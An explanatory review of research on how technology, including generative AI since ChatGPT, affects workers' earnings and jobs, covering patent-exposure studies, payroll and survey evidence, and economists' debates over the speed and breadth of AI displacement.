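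Suppose 70 percent of a claims clerk's tasks are routine, and insurers receive ten breakthrough patents, each with a similarity of 0.5 to those tasks. The clerk's labour-saving exposure is 0.7 × log(6), or about 1.25. Exposure is zero in a year without such patents, even though the job is just as routine. The measure therefore depends on which inventions appeared, rather than on how easily a machine could do the job in principle.

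The researchers then measured how each worker's average earnings changed from the previous three years to the next five. They compared these changes among people of similar age and past earnings who worked in the same industry but different occupations, or in the same occupation but different industries.

### Losses by age, pay and education

The table shows how earnings change when exposure rises from the median to the 90th percentile. Asterisks mark estimates that are not statistically significant.

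| Workers already in the job | Labour-saving technology | Complementary technology |
|---|---|---|
| All | −2.1% | −1.3% |
| Aged 25–35 | −2.2% | 0.0%* |
| Aged 35–45 | −1.5% | −1.7% |
| Aged 45–55 | −2.8% | −1.8% |
| Lowest-paid quarter among their peers | −2.1% | −0.9%* |
| Second quarter | −1.7% | −0.9%* |
| Third quarter | −2.1% | −1.1% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | −2.3% | −2.0% |
| Best-paid 5 percent among their peers | −2.6% | −4.6% |
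| Without a four-year degree | −2.0% | −1.0% |
| With a four-year degree | −2.4% | −1.6% |

"Peers" are people in the same occupation and industry, so the best-paid 5 percent includes top clerks as well as top engineers.

Labour-saving technology lowered earnings in every group, and a degree gave no protection. The one clear exception was people in jobs built around personal contact, who lost almost nothing from either kind of technology. One of the two methods Kogan and colleagues used shows significantly larger losses for people aged 45 to 55 than for those under 35, so their description of the losses as unrelated to age is a little too strong. Their study includes nobody over 55, but Dutch and German research found that the oldest workers did worst when their firms automated.

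Complementary technology harmed older and better-paid workers most. Across the occupation as a whole, however, the same increase in exposure raised employment by about 8 percent over ten years and did not clearly change average earnings. New entrants earned about 4 percent more than similar incumbents had earned before.

Firms might invent technology for jobs that were already in trouble, which would make the technology look more harmful than it was. To check this, the researchers predicted each job's exposure from earlier breakthroughs in other technical fields. They still found losses from labour-saving technology and a large loss among the best-paid 5 percent. The average loss from complementary technology stayed similar in size but was no longer statistically significant, so the evidence of losses is stronger for experts than for incumbents in general.

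### Why a useful tool can lower an expert's pay

In a hypothetical firm, a junior architect earns $60,000. A senior colleague earns $90,000 because, after 20 years, she can estimate building costs far better than anyone else there. The firm then buys cost-estimating software that makes every architect 10 percent more productive but halves the value of the senior architect's estimating skill, from $30,000 to $15,000.

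The junior architect's pay rises to $66,000. The senior architect's pay falls about 8 percent, to $82,500 (1.1 × $75,000). She is still the better architect, and the software has helped her too, but that benefit is smaller than the loss in the value of her knowledge.

The researchers' model captures this with an extra term in the equation for earnings growth:

$$-\big(\beta + \omega\,[\log l_i - \overline{\log l}\,]\big)\,\xi^{N}_i$$

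Here $\xi^N_i$ is worker $i$'s exposure to complementary technology, $l_i$ is the worker's skill with the old method, and the bar marks the average among incumbents. All incumbents lose some skill, measured by $\beta$, and those with above-average skill lose an additional amount set by $\omega$. Braxton and Taska's explanation for laid-off workers is related, but it applies only after a worker loses the job.

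Earnings can't prove that these workers' skills lost value, since high pay may reflect seniority or a generous employer. The pattern remained when the researchers adjusted for location, union membership and the employer's average wage, which makes skill a more likely explanation.

### A few large losses behind the average

To see how concentrated the losses were, Kogan and colleagues looked for workers who had left their employer within five years and whose earnings growth was in the lowest fifth of all workers. These workers' earnings had fallen by about 60 percent on average.

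Around 17 percent of workers lost their jobs by this definition. Greater exposure to labour-saving technology raised that share by 1.1 percentage points, enough to account for about half of the average earnings loss. Among the best-paid 5 percent, complementary technology raised the share by 3.8 points, which accounts for about three-quarters of their earnings loss. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2020), in *Technological Innovation and Labor Income Risk*, similarly found that after a firm innovated, the worst losses were concentrated among workers who moved, not those who stayed.

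This definition of job loss is imperfect because it relies partly on the fall in earnings that job loss is meant to explain. It also relies on wages reported by employers, so an engineer who leaves to become a self-employed consultant may appear to have lost nearly all their earnings. Highly paid professionals are probably more likely than clerks to make this move.

The main estimates also leave out benefits that everyone in an industry shares. When an industry's overall exposure to new technology rose by one standard deviation, its workers' earnings grew about 2.5 percent more over five years. An exposed worker could therefore fall behind colleagues and still be better off than without the technology. The industry-wide figure and the main estimates use different units, so subtracting one from the other would not give the net effect.

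Patents are an indirect measure because they show when a technology was invented and by whom, but not when an employer started using it. If a software company patents a tool for banks, the main analysis counts the patent in the software industry. The results were similar when the researchers spread patents across the industries that buy from the inventor's industry.

### A projection for AI

Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues applied their model to AI in an undated set of slides, also titled *Technology and Labor Displacement*. They used GPT-4 to classify which tasks AI could do and which it could help with, then used their model to project five-year effects on earnings from those classifications. The slides use somewhat different estimates from the 2025 paper, whose main text does not include this projection.

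| Occupations | Tasks AI takes over | Tasks AI helps with | Loss of old skills | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative | −6.9% | +6.8% | −8.6% | −8.7% |
| Business and financial | −1.5% | +7.7% | −9.6% | −3.5% |
| Computing and mathematical | −2.0% | +5.8% | −7.3% | −3.5% |
| Management | −0.7% | +4.7% | −5.8% | −1.9% |
| Legal | −0.8% | +3.3% | −4.1% | −1.6% |
| All occupations | −2.7% | +5.0% | −6.2% | −4.0% |

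Office staff lose the most because AI takes over more of their tasks. For graduate occupations, nearly all of the harm comes from old skills losing value, but that part of the projection follows directly from the model's assumptions. For every occupation in the projection, the loss from old skills losing value is about 1.26 times the gain from AI's help, so the more AI helps an occupation, the more its existing workers lose. The ratio comes from earlier technologies, and the projection doesn't test whether it holds for AI.

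The projection also leaves out industry-wide gains and assumes every industry adopts AI equally. AI systems have improved a lot since GPT-4 made these judgements, so some of the tasks in the second column may now belong in the first.

### Bank staff with old and new technical skills

Pay relative to one's peers is only a rough guide to whether a person's skills are out of date. In *Technology in the Banking Sector and the Importance of Modern Skills*, Benmelech, Fedyk and colleagues (2024) measured this more directly, using the skills that bank employees listed on their online profiles. They matched about 236,000 people's 2015 profiles with their 2020 career records. The main results cover the 41,043 who had technical skills and complete records. Most bank employees who listed their education had at least a bachelor's degree.

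To estimate how new each skill was, the researchers divided its average number of Google searches in 2010–2015 by the average in 2004–2009. They classed the quarter of skills whose searches grew fastest as modern, including cloud computing and Git, a tool for tracking changes to code. The slowest quarter counted as old, including COBOL, a programming language from 1959. They then ranked employees by the average score of their skills.

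The researchers measured whether each person had moved to a different employer and a lower rank by 2020. They compared the quarter of employees who had the most modern skills to the middle half, adjusting for age, education, rank and time with the employer.

| | All ages | Youngest third | Middle third | Oldest third (over 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who left and moved down | 9.8% | 6.5% | 9.7% | 13.3% |
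| Difference with modern skills (points) | −2.7 | −1.4 | −2.6 | −3.9 |
| Difference as a share of the first row | −28% | −22% | −26% | −29% |

Modern skills seem to have helped employees of every age. Benmelech and colleagues emphasise that these skills mattered most for older employees, which is true in percentage points. But older employees were also about twice as likely as the youngest to move down in the first place, and the proportional reduction was only slightly larger for them (last row).

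The disadvantage of having old skills was clearest at banks that were cutting staff. Where headcount had fallen by at least 10 percent, employees over 40 with the oldest skills were 5.7 percentage points more likely to leave and move down than employees in the same age group whose skills were of middling age. Across all banks, the difference was small and not statistically significant. This pattern fits Braxton and Taska's account of laid-off workers.

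People who keep learning new tools may also be more ambitious or have better managers, and the comparison can't account for such differences. However, the pattern reversed for soft skills, such as managing people, where employees with longer-established skills did better. This gives some reassurance, because if modern skills were only a sign of an energetic, up-to-date person, newer soft skills should have helped too.

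Google searches may be a poor measure of what employers want. The method classes HTML and Linux as old, though both are still widely used. The outcome also does not measure pay, and it may miss people who left banking and did not find another job. The December 2024 draft is labeled "preliminary and incomplete" and contains inconsistencies. For example, its text gives the benefit of long-established soft skills as 3.55 points, while its table gives 1.55.

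### The fading advantage of technical degrees

Skills can also lose value without anybody losing a job. In *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, Deming and Noray (2020) studied American graduates in fields where employers' requirements change quickly, such as computing and engineering. These graduates start with a large pay advantage over other graduates because they have just learned what employers want. The advantage shrinks as new skills replace those they learned at university. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated that it fell by more than half within the first ten years of work.

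Workers' pay advantage can shrink even while their pay rises. Suppose an engineer starts on $70,000 and a history graduate on $50,000, a lead of 40 percent. If they earn $96,000 and $80,000 ten years later, the engineer's pay has risen by $26,000, but the lead has halved to 20 percent. Some of the decline in the advantage may also reflect other graduates catching up as they gain experience.

Starting a career in a fast-changing industry carries a similar risk. According to Kogan and colleagues, Hombert and Matray found that French workers who began their careers in information technology during the 1990s internet boom later saw their wages fall sharply relative to those in other sectors. Some of that decline may be due to the end of the boom rather than to technology making their skills outdated.

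### Losses in percent, in money and in time out of work

Whether graduates lose more than other workers after a layoff depends on how the loss is measured.

| | Clerk | Analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Old yearly pay | $40,000 | $120,000 |
| Time without work | 6 months | 3 months |
| New yearly pay | $32,000 (−20%) | $102,000 (−15%) |
| Earnings lost over two years | $32,000 | $61,500 |
| Loss as a share of two years' old pay | 40% | 26% |

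The analyst finds work sooner than the clerk and loses a smaller share of earnings, but loses nearly twice as much money. The clerk is probably still worse off, because the clerk has less to live on and perhaps less in savings.

Earnings losses after a layoff vary widely. Athey and colleagues estimated that, after Swedish workplaces closed, the worst-affected tenth of workers lost about half of their earnings in the following year, while the least-affected tenth lost less than 6 percent. The worst-affected workers tended to be low-paid, and many of them did not find another job. This suggests that the chance of finding work accounts for much of the difference between groups, although low-paid workers are not always the least educated.

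Goldman Sachs found smaller losses among displaced workers with a college education, while the patent study found that a degree made little difference. Both can be true because Goldman Sachs looked only at people who had lost a job, whereas the patent study covers everyone exposed to a technology, most of whom kept their jobs. A degree may help people recover from a layoff without protecting the value of what they know.

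A similar percentage loss also costs high earners more in dollars. The estimated loss for the best-paid 5 percent among their peers is 4.6 percent, or about $7,000 a year for someone earning $150,000. A loss of 2.1 percent costs someone earning $50,000 about $1,000 a year.

### American mathematicians after the Soviet collapse

Sudden competition can harm even elite researchers. When the Soviet Union collapsed, many of its mathematicians emigrated, and a large group settled in the United States. They had worked largely apart from Western researchers, and Soviet mathematics was strong in some branches and less active in others. Americans in the branches where it was strong suddenly faced many new experts, while those in other branches faced hardly any.

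Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, used records of publications, citations and university posts to compare American mathematicians whose research overlapped more with that of the Soviets with those whose research overlapped less. Those with the most overlap became less productive. They were more likely to move to lower-ranked institutions or stop publishing, and less likely to write a paper that became a major success. The Soviet newcomers' work roughly made up for the fall in the Americans' output, but Borjas and Doran found no sign that it greatly increased the total.

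These mathematicians were about as educated as anyone can be, yet switching to another speciality was not easy for them. The results measure research output but not earnings, and a tenured professor can publish less without losing salary.

Competition from the Soviet mathematicians also differed from automation in that each newcomer could fill only one post and only a limited number could emigrate, whereas a firm can copy software as often as it likes. But automation can also increase demand for a service, as Bessen argues. University posts and space in leading journals did not expand in that way when the mathematicians arrived, so one person's success was more likely to come at another's expense. The newcomers brought theorems and methods that Americans could learn from, but for Americans in the same speciality, this did not make up for the extra competition.

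## Early data on workers exposed to AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT, which brought generative AI to the general public, in November 2022. Economists have since looked for its effects on jobs in payrolls, tax registers and surveys. Few of these records show who uses AI at work or who lost a job because of it, so most studies compare occupations by their AI exposure, the share of their tasks that AI could do or speed up.

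### How researchers measure exposure

One widely used exposure score comes from Eloundou and colleagues, who had GPT-4 rate the tasks in a US government database of occupations. A task counts as 1 if a chatbot alone could at least halve the time it takes, and as 0.5 if the saving would require extra software. If 6 of an occupation's 20 tasks fall in the first group and 8 in the second, its score is (6 + 4)/20, or 0.5.

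Other scores are based on what people already use AI for. Anthropic sorts conversations with its model Claude by task. It also separates uses in which Claude does the task (automation) from those in which it helps a person do it (complementary use).

A high AI exposure score does not mean an occupation will lose jobs. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because software would soon read scans better. American regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI products for medical imaging, yet the United States is short of radiologists, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* Radiologists also check patients' histories, judge urgency and sign reports, and an ageing population needs more scans.

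Another weakness of exposure scores is that exposed occupations are mostly office jobs, many of which require a degree and can be done from home. Anything else that hurts these jobs can therefore look like an effect of AI.

### American payroll records

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, the firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. The paper grouped occupations into fifths by their exposure to AI.

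Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths fell by about 11 percent. In the other three fifths it grew by about 10 percent. For every 100 young workers who held exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end, and there would have been 110 if exposed jobs had kept pace. The shortfall is

$$1 - \frac{89}{110} \approx 0.19$$

or 19 percent. About half of it is an actual decline, and the rest is growth that the exposed jobs missed.

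Experienced workers show no such gap. The number of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths of occupations grew by about 10 percent. Employment at these firms rose by 6 percent overall and by 4 percent in the most exposed fifth, so there is no sign of widespread displacement.

The number of young workers fell because firms hired fewer of them. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell after 2022, at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. This is reassuring for those already employed, but not conclusive, because departures include both resignations and layoffs, and a drop in resignations could hide some extra layoffs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of Californian unemployment claims that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates.

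Base pay changed much less than employment. Among people who stayed with the same employer, raises were slightly smaller in exposed jobs at every age. The records leave out bonuses and company shares, which make up a large part of pay in many of the most exposed jobs, so an experienced analyst could have lost a good deal of income without any change in these figures.

The type of AI use also mattered. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less where the automation score was one standard deviation higher, and the effect was smaller for older workers. Complementary use had no clear effect on young workers' employment, while employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster where such use was common. Kogan and colleagues found that earlier complementary technology lowered the earnings of experienced, well-paid incumbents, but employment counts would not show a similar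 loss of earnings from AI.

The 19 percent figure compares successive groups of young workers rather than following the same people, since most of those aged 22 to 25 in 2022 had left the age group by 2026. Those whom firms did not hire may have found other work, as young women did after telephone exchanges switched to dial. Growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the loss at these firms. Their total number of 22- to 25-year-olds still fell by 2 percent, while every older age group grew.

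### Evidence from other countries and surveys

French records show a similar split between entrants and incumbents. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 contracts a year among people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts were ending too, and firms that used AI intensively had about the same total employment as other firms.

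Hiring can fall without any loss of jobs. If 15 people a year leave an office of 100, it has to hire 15 to stay the same size. If only 10 leave, it hires 10, so hiring drops by a third while the office still has 100 jobs. Young people looking for work are still worse off, because there are fewer vacancies.

Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring in Canada, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026).

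The best evidence on workers who already had jobs comes from Denmark. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard 2026) linked a survey of workers' chatbot use to official records of earnings and hours. Most employers in exposed occupations had encouraged or introduced chatbots, and workers said the tools made them more productive. Yet the paper found no effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release, and its estimates rule out an average change of more than 2 percent. As at the Dutch firms that automated, a small average change could still hide large losses for a few people.

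According to a summary of *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Danish workers who adopted chatbots were somewhat more likely to move into new occupations, often IT support or clerical work. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers. People tend to switch when they have a good offer, so chatbots may not have caused the faster growth.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examines unemployment among new graduates in the United States in June, July and August 2026. Their unemployment rate was not unusually high compared with earlier summers, and it had not risen significantly compared with the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. A broader rate that included people who wanted a job but were not looking for one was nearly two percentage points higher, but it had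 not risen significantly either.

This is compatible with the payroll results. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a café counts as employed in an unemployment survey, but does not appear in the exposed occupations in the ADP records.

### Why the results differ

The findings differ partly because the studies cover different people. The Danish study tracks people who had jobs and used chatbots, so its estimates for individual workers leave out harm to people who were not hired. Its follow-up also ends in late 2024.

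The ADP sample has too many large firms and exposed jobs to represent the whole country, and following the same firms leaves out young people who join new firms. In the ADP data, employment of the youngest workers grew 13 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap was 2 points and not clearly different from zero.

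The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They differ mainly on education, health and public administration. The Census Bureau had changed how it weights the survey, which may account for some of the difference. The 19 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate for the whole economy, but it may be reasonably accurate for the private offices where many graduates start.

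The choice of exposure score seems to matter less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five alternative scores, and youth employment in the most exposed fifth fell by 10 to 13 percent with each.

A more serious objection is that the hiring cuts began for other reasons. Google economists blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). US rates began to rise in March 2022, about when vacancies in the most exposed occupations peaked and eight months before ChatGPT's release. Others point to remote work, which may make firms less willing to hire beginners who need supervision, or to schooling lost during the pandemic.

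The table shows how far such explanations reduce the gap. Each figure is the percentage-point difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations from November 2022 to June 2026. An asterisk marks figures that are not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

| Adjusted for | Ages 22–25 | Ages 26–30 | Ages 35–40 | Ages 50 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
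| Nothing | −17.9 | −4.8* | +0.1* | −0.9* |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −6.2* | −1.1* | −0.9* |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −6.6* | +1.5* | −2.7* |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1* | −4.5* | +1.3* | −2.9* |
| All three | −8.0* | −4.4* | +1.4* | −2.9* |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, though the measure of sensitivity to rates comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected software firms. But the gap kept widening after rates had stabilised and begun to fall, which is hard to explain if rates were the main cause.

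The role of remote work is less settled. Accounting for it narrows the gap only a little in the ADP records, but in online career profiles and job advertisements, Lambert and Schindler found that it explained much of the link between AI exposure and youth employment. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations that allow remote work.

Adjusting for education makes the largest difference, cutting the gap by half. If graduate jobs did badly because the pandemic left graduates less well prepared, the smaller gap is the better estimate of AI's effect. But if they did badly because AI is good at what universities teach, the adjustment removes part of that effect.

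The pandemic also distorted the starting point. Exposed occupations gained 13 points on the least exposed ones between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then lost about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the gain, returning exposed occupations to their 2018–2019 level relative to the least exposed ones by November 2022. The other 17 points came afterward, so a return to normal cannot explain them.

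There is good evidence that firms cut back on hiring young people for jobs exposed to AI, at least in the United States and France. It is still uncertain how much of that cut is due to AI, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not present their figures as causal estimates.

### People who lost exposed jobs

These studies provide little evidence about displaced workers, because most incumbents kept their jobs. Goldman Sachs studied displaced workers directly in a note that Fortune reported in October 2026, using data from the government's displaced-worker survey on more than 15,000 people who had lost jobs between 2016 and 2025 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*).

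People who had lost AI-exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year after losing their jobs. The delay in returning to full-time work was about five weeks for those aged 35 or over and three weeks for younger people, who also held fewer temporary jobs before returning. Fortune's summary line suggests that the new jobs were also exposed to AI, which would put these workers at risk of being displaced the same way again.

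The extra month matches what Goldman found for earlier technologies, but the bank again inferred the cause of each job loss from the person's occupation. The one-year figure is also less reliable than the other. The latest survey took place in January 2026, when only people displaced around the start of 2025 could have been out of work for a full year, so the estimate probably depends on a small number of people or on a projection.

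Nobody has a reliable count of how many people have lost jobs to AI. Employers cited AI for about 120,000 announced job cuts in the first nine months of 2026, or 21 percent of the total, more than for any other reason. Goldman's running total since May 2023 is 208,000, according to *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026). That equals about 3 percent of the 7.4 million Americans displaced from their jobs for any reason between 2023 and 2025.

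Workers' answers suggest a far higher number. In a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in summer 2026, about 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). Among roughly 160 million workers, that would be nearly 5 million people, or about two-thirds of everyone displaced in those three years. That share is hard to believe. Only about 40 respondents reported losing a job to AI, and a worker may not know why a manager cut the job.

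Employers' explanations are also unreliable. The French Treasury, DG Trésor, notes that some firms blame AI for layoffs they are making for other reasons. Other firms might prefer not to mention AI, or might leave posts empty without announcing it.

### At most four years of follow-up

ChatGPT came out only four years ago, so any earnings losses it caused can be tracked for four years at most. The Danish estimates stop after two years, and the Goldman results cover roughly the first year after a job loss. But Goldman measured the scarring from earlier technologies over ten years, and in Edin and colleagues' stricter comparison of Swedish workers, losses took five to ten years to appear.

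Short follow-ups can also exaggerate the harm. Earnings usually fall most in the first year after a layoff, when many people are still looking for work, and partly recover once they find jobs. The extra month of searching costs a worker earning $48,000 a year about $4,000. If the next job also pays 5 percent less for ten years, the worker loses another $24,000, but it is not possible to tell from the current data whether that will happen.

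It is unknown whether young people who could not get a job exposed to AI enter the occupation later or stay in lower-paid work. Payroll records from a fixed set of firms cannot show this, because they contain nothing about applicants those firms turned away. National registers could, since they cover every employer and follow people from school onward.

The people affected so far may also differ from those affected later. The Danish results concern the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, which could do much less than current systems. Workers who lost exposed jobs in 2025 looked for new ones while most experienced people in their occupations were still employed. In a larger wave of layoffs, displaced workers would compete with many more applicants. The next displaced-worker survey is due in January 2028, and people who lost their jobs in 2025 will not reach the ten-year mark until 2035.

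## Arguments over whether the earlier record applies to AI

Nobody has been able to follow workers displaced by generative AI for more than four years, so forecasts of how they will fare rely heavily on evidence from earlier technologies. Most office workers affected by those technologies had years to adjust and could move into work that was not yet automated. Much of the argument about AI is over whether displaced graduates will have the same advantages.

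### Speed

AT&T took almost sixty years to convert its exchanges, and the declining occupations in the Swedish study shrank slowly enough for many people to leave before they had to. AI is improving much faster than that. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls that in 2023 a chatbot could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In autumn 2026, an AI system took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven well-known problems in mathematics. AI also does a growing share of AI research. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26 percent of the company's research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February.

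Current AI systems cannot do most office jobs from start to finish. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) concedes that these systems are worse than people at almost everything and cannot automate all white-collar work. GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but cannot replace Patel's video editor. Progress has been fastest on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as proofs and well-specified pieces of code.

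Patel nevertheless expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. Patel reasons that a computer can also check much of AI research, for example by measuring how well a model predicts text that was not in its training data, so AI systems should equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. These systems would then make several years' worth of progress in one year, and the AI they built would be able to learn ordinary jobs.

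Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks this will probably take longer. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil puts the chance of such a feedback loop in the next three years at 10 to 20 percent, because there is too little evidence that AI could keep speeding up research with a fixed supply of computing power. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, a decade after Patel's, but a graduate who is 30 now will be only 44 then.

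In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement calling for urgent preparation, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Anton Korinek, an organiser who is on leave from the University of Virginia at Anthropic, said that steam, electricity and computers gave societies decades to adapt, but AI may give them only a few years. Two days later the statement had nearly 2,000 signatories, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

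Wilson (2026) points out in *More than 200 economists call for urgent AI workforce policies* that the statement lists large-scale job displacement as a risk but gives no timeline and names no occupations or specific policies. People with very different forecasts could therefore sign it. Daron Acemoglu did, although he expects net job losses over the next five years to stay below 2 to 4 percent.

Acemoglu gave that estimate on a Goldman Sachs podcast in June 2026. Another guest, Neil Thompson of MIT, argued that employers will adopt AI much more slowly than its abilities grow. A firm has to give the system the information it needs, which may include private records, and the system has to cost less than the person doing the work. Thompson noted that firms have automated only a fraction of the routine tasks that looked suitable for computers in the 1980s.

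A technology that spreads slowly across a country can still displace workers suddenly, as it did telephone operators when their town switched to dial. Recessions can also bunch layoffs together. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. Lichtenberg (2026) added in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that Goldman considers the wave of AI layoffs delayed and expects another year of little hiring or firing.

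Joseph Briggs, the Goldman economist behind these forecasts, expects AI to displace 9 percent of American workers, about 15 million people, over ten years. He thinks unemployment will rise by less than 1 percentage point in any year. A rough formula shows how much this depends on speed:

$$\Delta u \approx \frac{D \times s}{L}$$

Here $\Delta u$ is the rise in the unemployment rate, $D$ is the number of people displaced each year, $s$ is the number of years they take to find work, and $L$ is the number of workers, roughly 160 million. If 15 million people lose their jobs over ten years, or 1.5 million a year, and each needs six months to find work, unemployment rises by about 0.5 points. If the same 15 million lose their jobs within two years, it rises by 2.3 points. With so many people looking at once, the search might take a year, and unemployment would then rise by 4.7 points.

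### Many occupations at once

Dial switching displaced one occupation, which employed about 2 percent of working women, but the earlier record also includes much broader changes. About 13 percent of Swedish employees in 1985 worked in occupations that later declined, and Briggs compares Goldman's 9 percent forecast for AI with the upheaval of the late 1990s and early 2000s. If that forecast is right, the number of people affected by AI may not be unprecedented.

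AI may differ from earlier automation in how similar the affected jobs are. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) presents a revised index that shifts AI exposure away from clinical, physical and face-to-face work and towards legal, financial and analytical work that relies on documents. On the revised index, 0.5 percent of the lowest-paid fifth of workers are in occupations that score above 0.5, compared with 4.7 percent on an older index. Most of the shift comes from adjusting the scores to match how people use Claude. Claude's users tend to have well-paid office jobs, so the shift partly reflects who has adopted AI so far.

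Displaced workers usually look first for work that resembles their old job. A typist in 1985 could become a secretary or a bookkeeper without learning much. A financial analyst displaced by AI might apply for jobs in accounting, consulting or market research, but AI can do parts of all three.

Thompson replies that AI can attempt almost anything but makes mistakes, so it is better suited to helping people than to replacing a whole step in a process. A spreadsheet does very little, but a firm can build it into a process and stop checking it because it never multiplies two numbers wrongly. Acemoglu similarly expects most early job losses to be among customer service and back-office staff, who hold eight or nine million American jobs, because most employers still lack reliable, easy-to-use AI applications for other work.

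Both economists describe limits that AI developers are trying to remove. If the developers succeed, fewer occupations will be safe from AI, and a displaced analyst will have fewer jobs to apply for.

### Where displaced graduates could go

Economists who expect people to find new work often use a framework from Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) summarises it as three effects. Machines take over tasks, which reduces the need for workers. They also lower costs, so firms may sell more and need more people for the remaining tasks. Finally, they create new tasks that people do better than machines.

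Suppose a claims department needs 100 hours of work a day and AI takes over 30 of them. Cheaper claims handling brings in 10 percent more business, which raises the remaining 70 hours to 77. If checking the AI's decisions and handling appeals add another 23 hours, the department needs as many staff as before. If those tasks add only 5 hours, the department needs 18 percent fewer staff.

Briggs expects new work to make up for the losses. On the podcast he said that about 85 percent of American job growth over the past 80 years came from new kinds of positions that technology created. The economy creates around 30 million jobs a year and destroys 29 million. Raising job creation by 5 percent would add 1.5 million jobs a year, or 15 million over ten years, which is the number he expects AI to displace.

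The 15 million figure is itself based on the earlier record. Briggs assumes that AI will raise productivity by 15 percent, then applies the historical relationship between productivity gains and job losses. In January, Fortune (2026) reported a Goldman forecast that used the same 15 percent but put displacement at 6 to 7 percent. The forecast therefore seems to have risen because Goldman changed its estimate of the historical relationship, not because it expected larger productivity gains from AI. The Miami Herald describes the rule as half a percentage point more job destruction for each 1 percent gain in productivity, which would give 7.5 percent. The forecast can't be evidence that AI will resemble earlier technologies, because it starts from that assumption.

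Acemoglu himself finds the framework less comforting than people sometimes do. He said that no law of economics makes job creation match job destruction. In his account, creation exceeded destruction in the 1950s and 1960s but has mostly fallen short since the late 1970s, which hurt men without degrees in particular. If the pattern since the late 1970s repeated with office workers bearing the losses, it would produce roughly the limited job losses he expects.

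The new jobs may also suit different people from those who lost work. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that Goldman counts 319,000 new construction jobs building data centres, against 208,000 layoffs that employers blamed on AI. Few displaced analysts could take those jobs without training, and the work on each site ends when the building is finished.

The consultancy McKinsey is more hopeful about the pay in growing occupations than about displaced workers' access to them. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 11 million Americans in declining occupations (range 6 to 16 million) may need to change jobs over the next decade. About 60 percent of growing employment could be in the highest-paid two-fifths of jobs, mostly in healthcare, construction and management. But only one in seven workers could move with little or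 no retraining, and roughly 85 percent of the growing jobs require a credential, which workers with degrees in other fields may lack.

Management is the most natural destination for many graduates, but AI could affect it indirectly. *On-the-job Learning and Automation in Career Paths* (Gaur, 2026) models careers in which people learn skills in one job that they need in the next, as when a financial analyst becomes a finance manager. In the model, automating a junior occupation can lead firms to automate more of the work above it, presumably because fewer juniors gain the necessary experience, which makes qualified managers scarcer and more expensive. Young people in the model soften the effect on relative wages by choosing different first jobs, but that option is not available to someone displaced at 45.

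If Patel is right about 2030, the argument that new work will employ displaced workers becomes much weaker, since AI could do most of the new tasks too. People would keep some jobs where customers prefer a person or where AI costs more. But cheap AI would limit what people could earn by competing with it.

### What graduates have to lose

Specialised skills raise a graduate's pay, but other employers may not reward them. Manning and Aguirre cite research by Braga, who found that displaced workers with a bachelor's degree lost 20 percent of their wages, compared with 3 percent for those who had not finished high school. Braga attributes this to the loss of training that was valuable mainly to the old employer. But in Sweden, Athey and colleagues found that more educated workers had smaller losses.

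The results may differ because Braga's is for wages, while the Swedish one is for yearly earnings, which also fall when someone is out of work.

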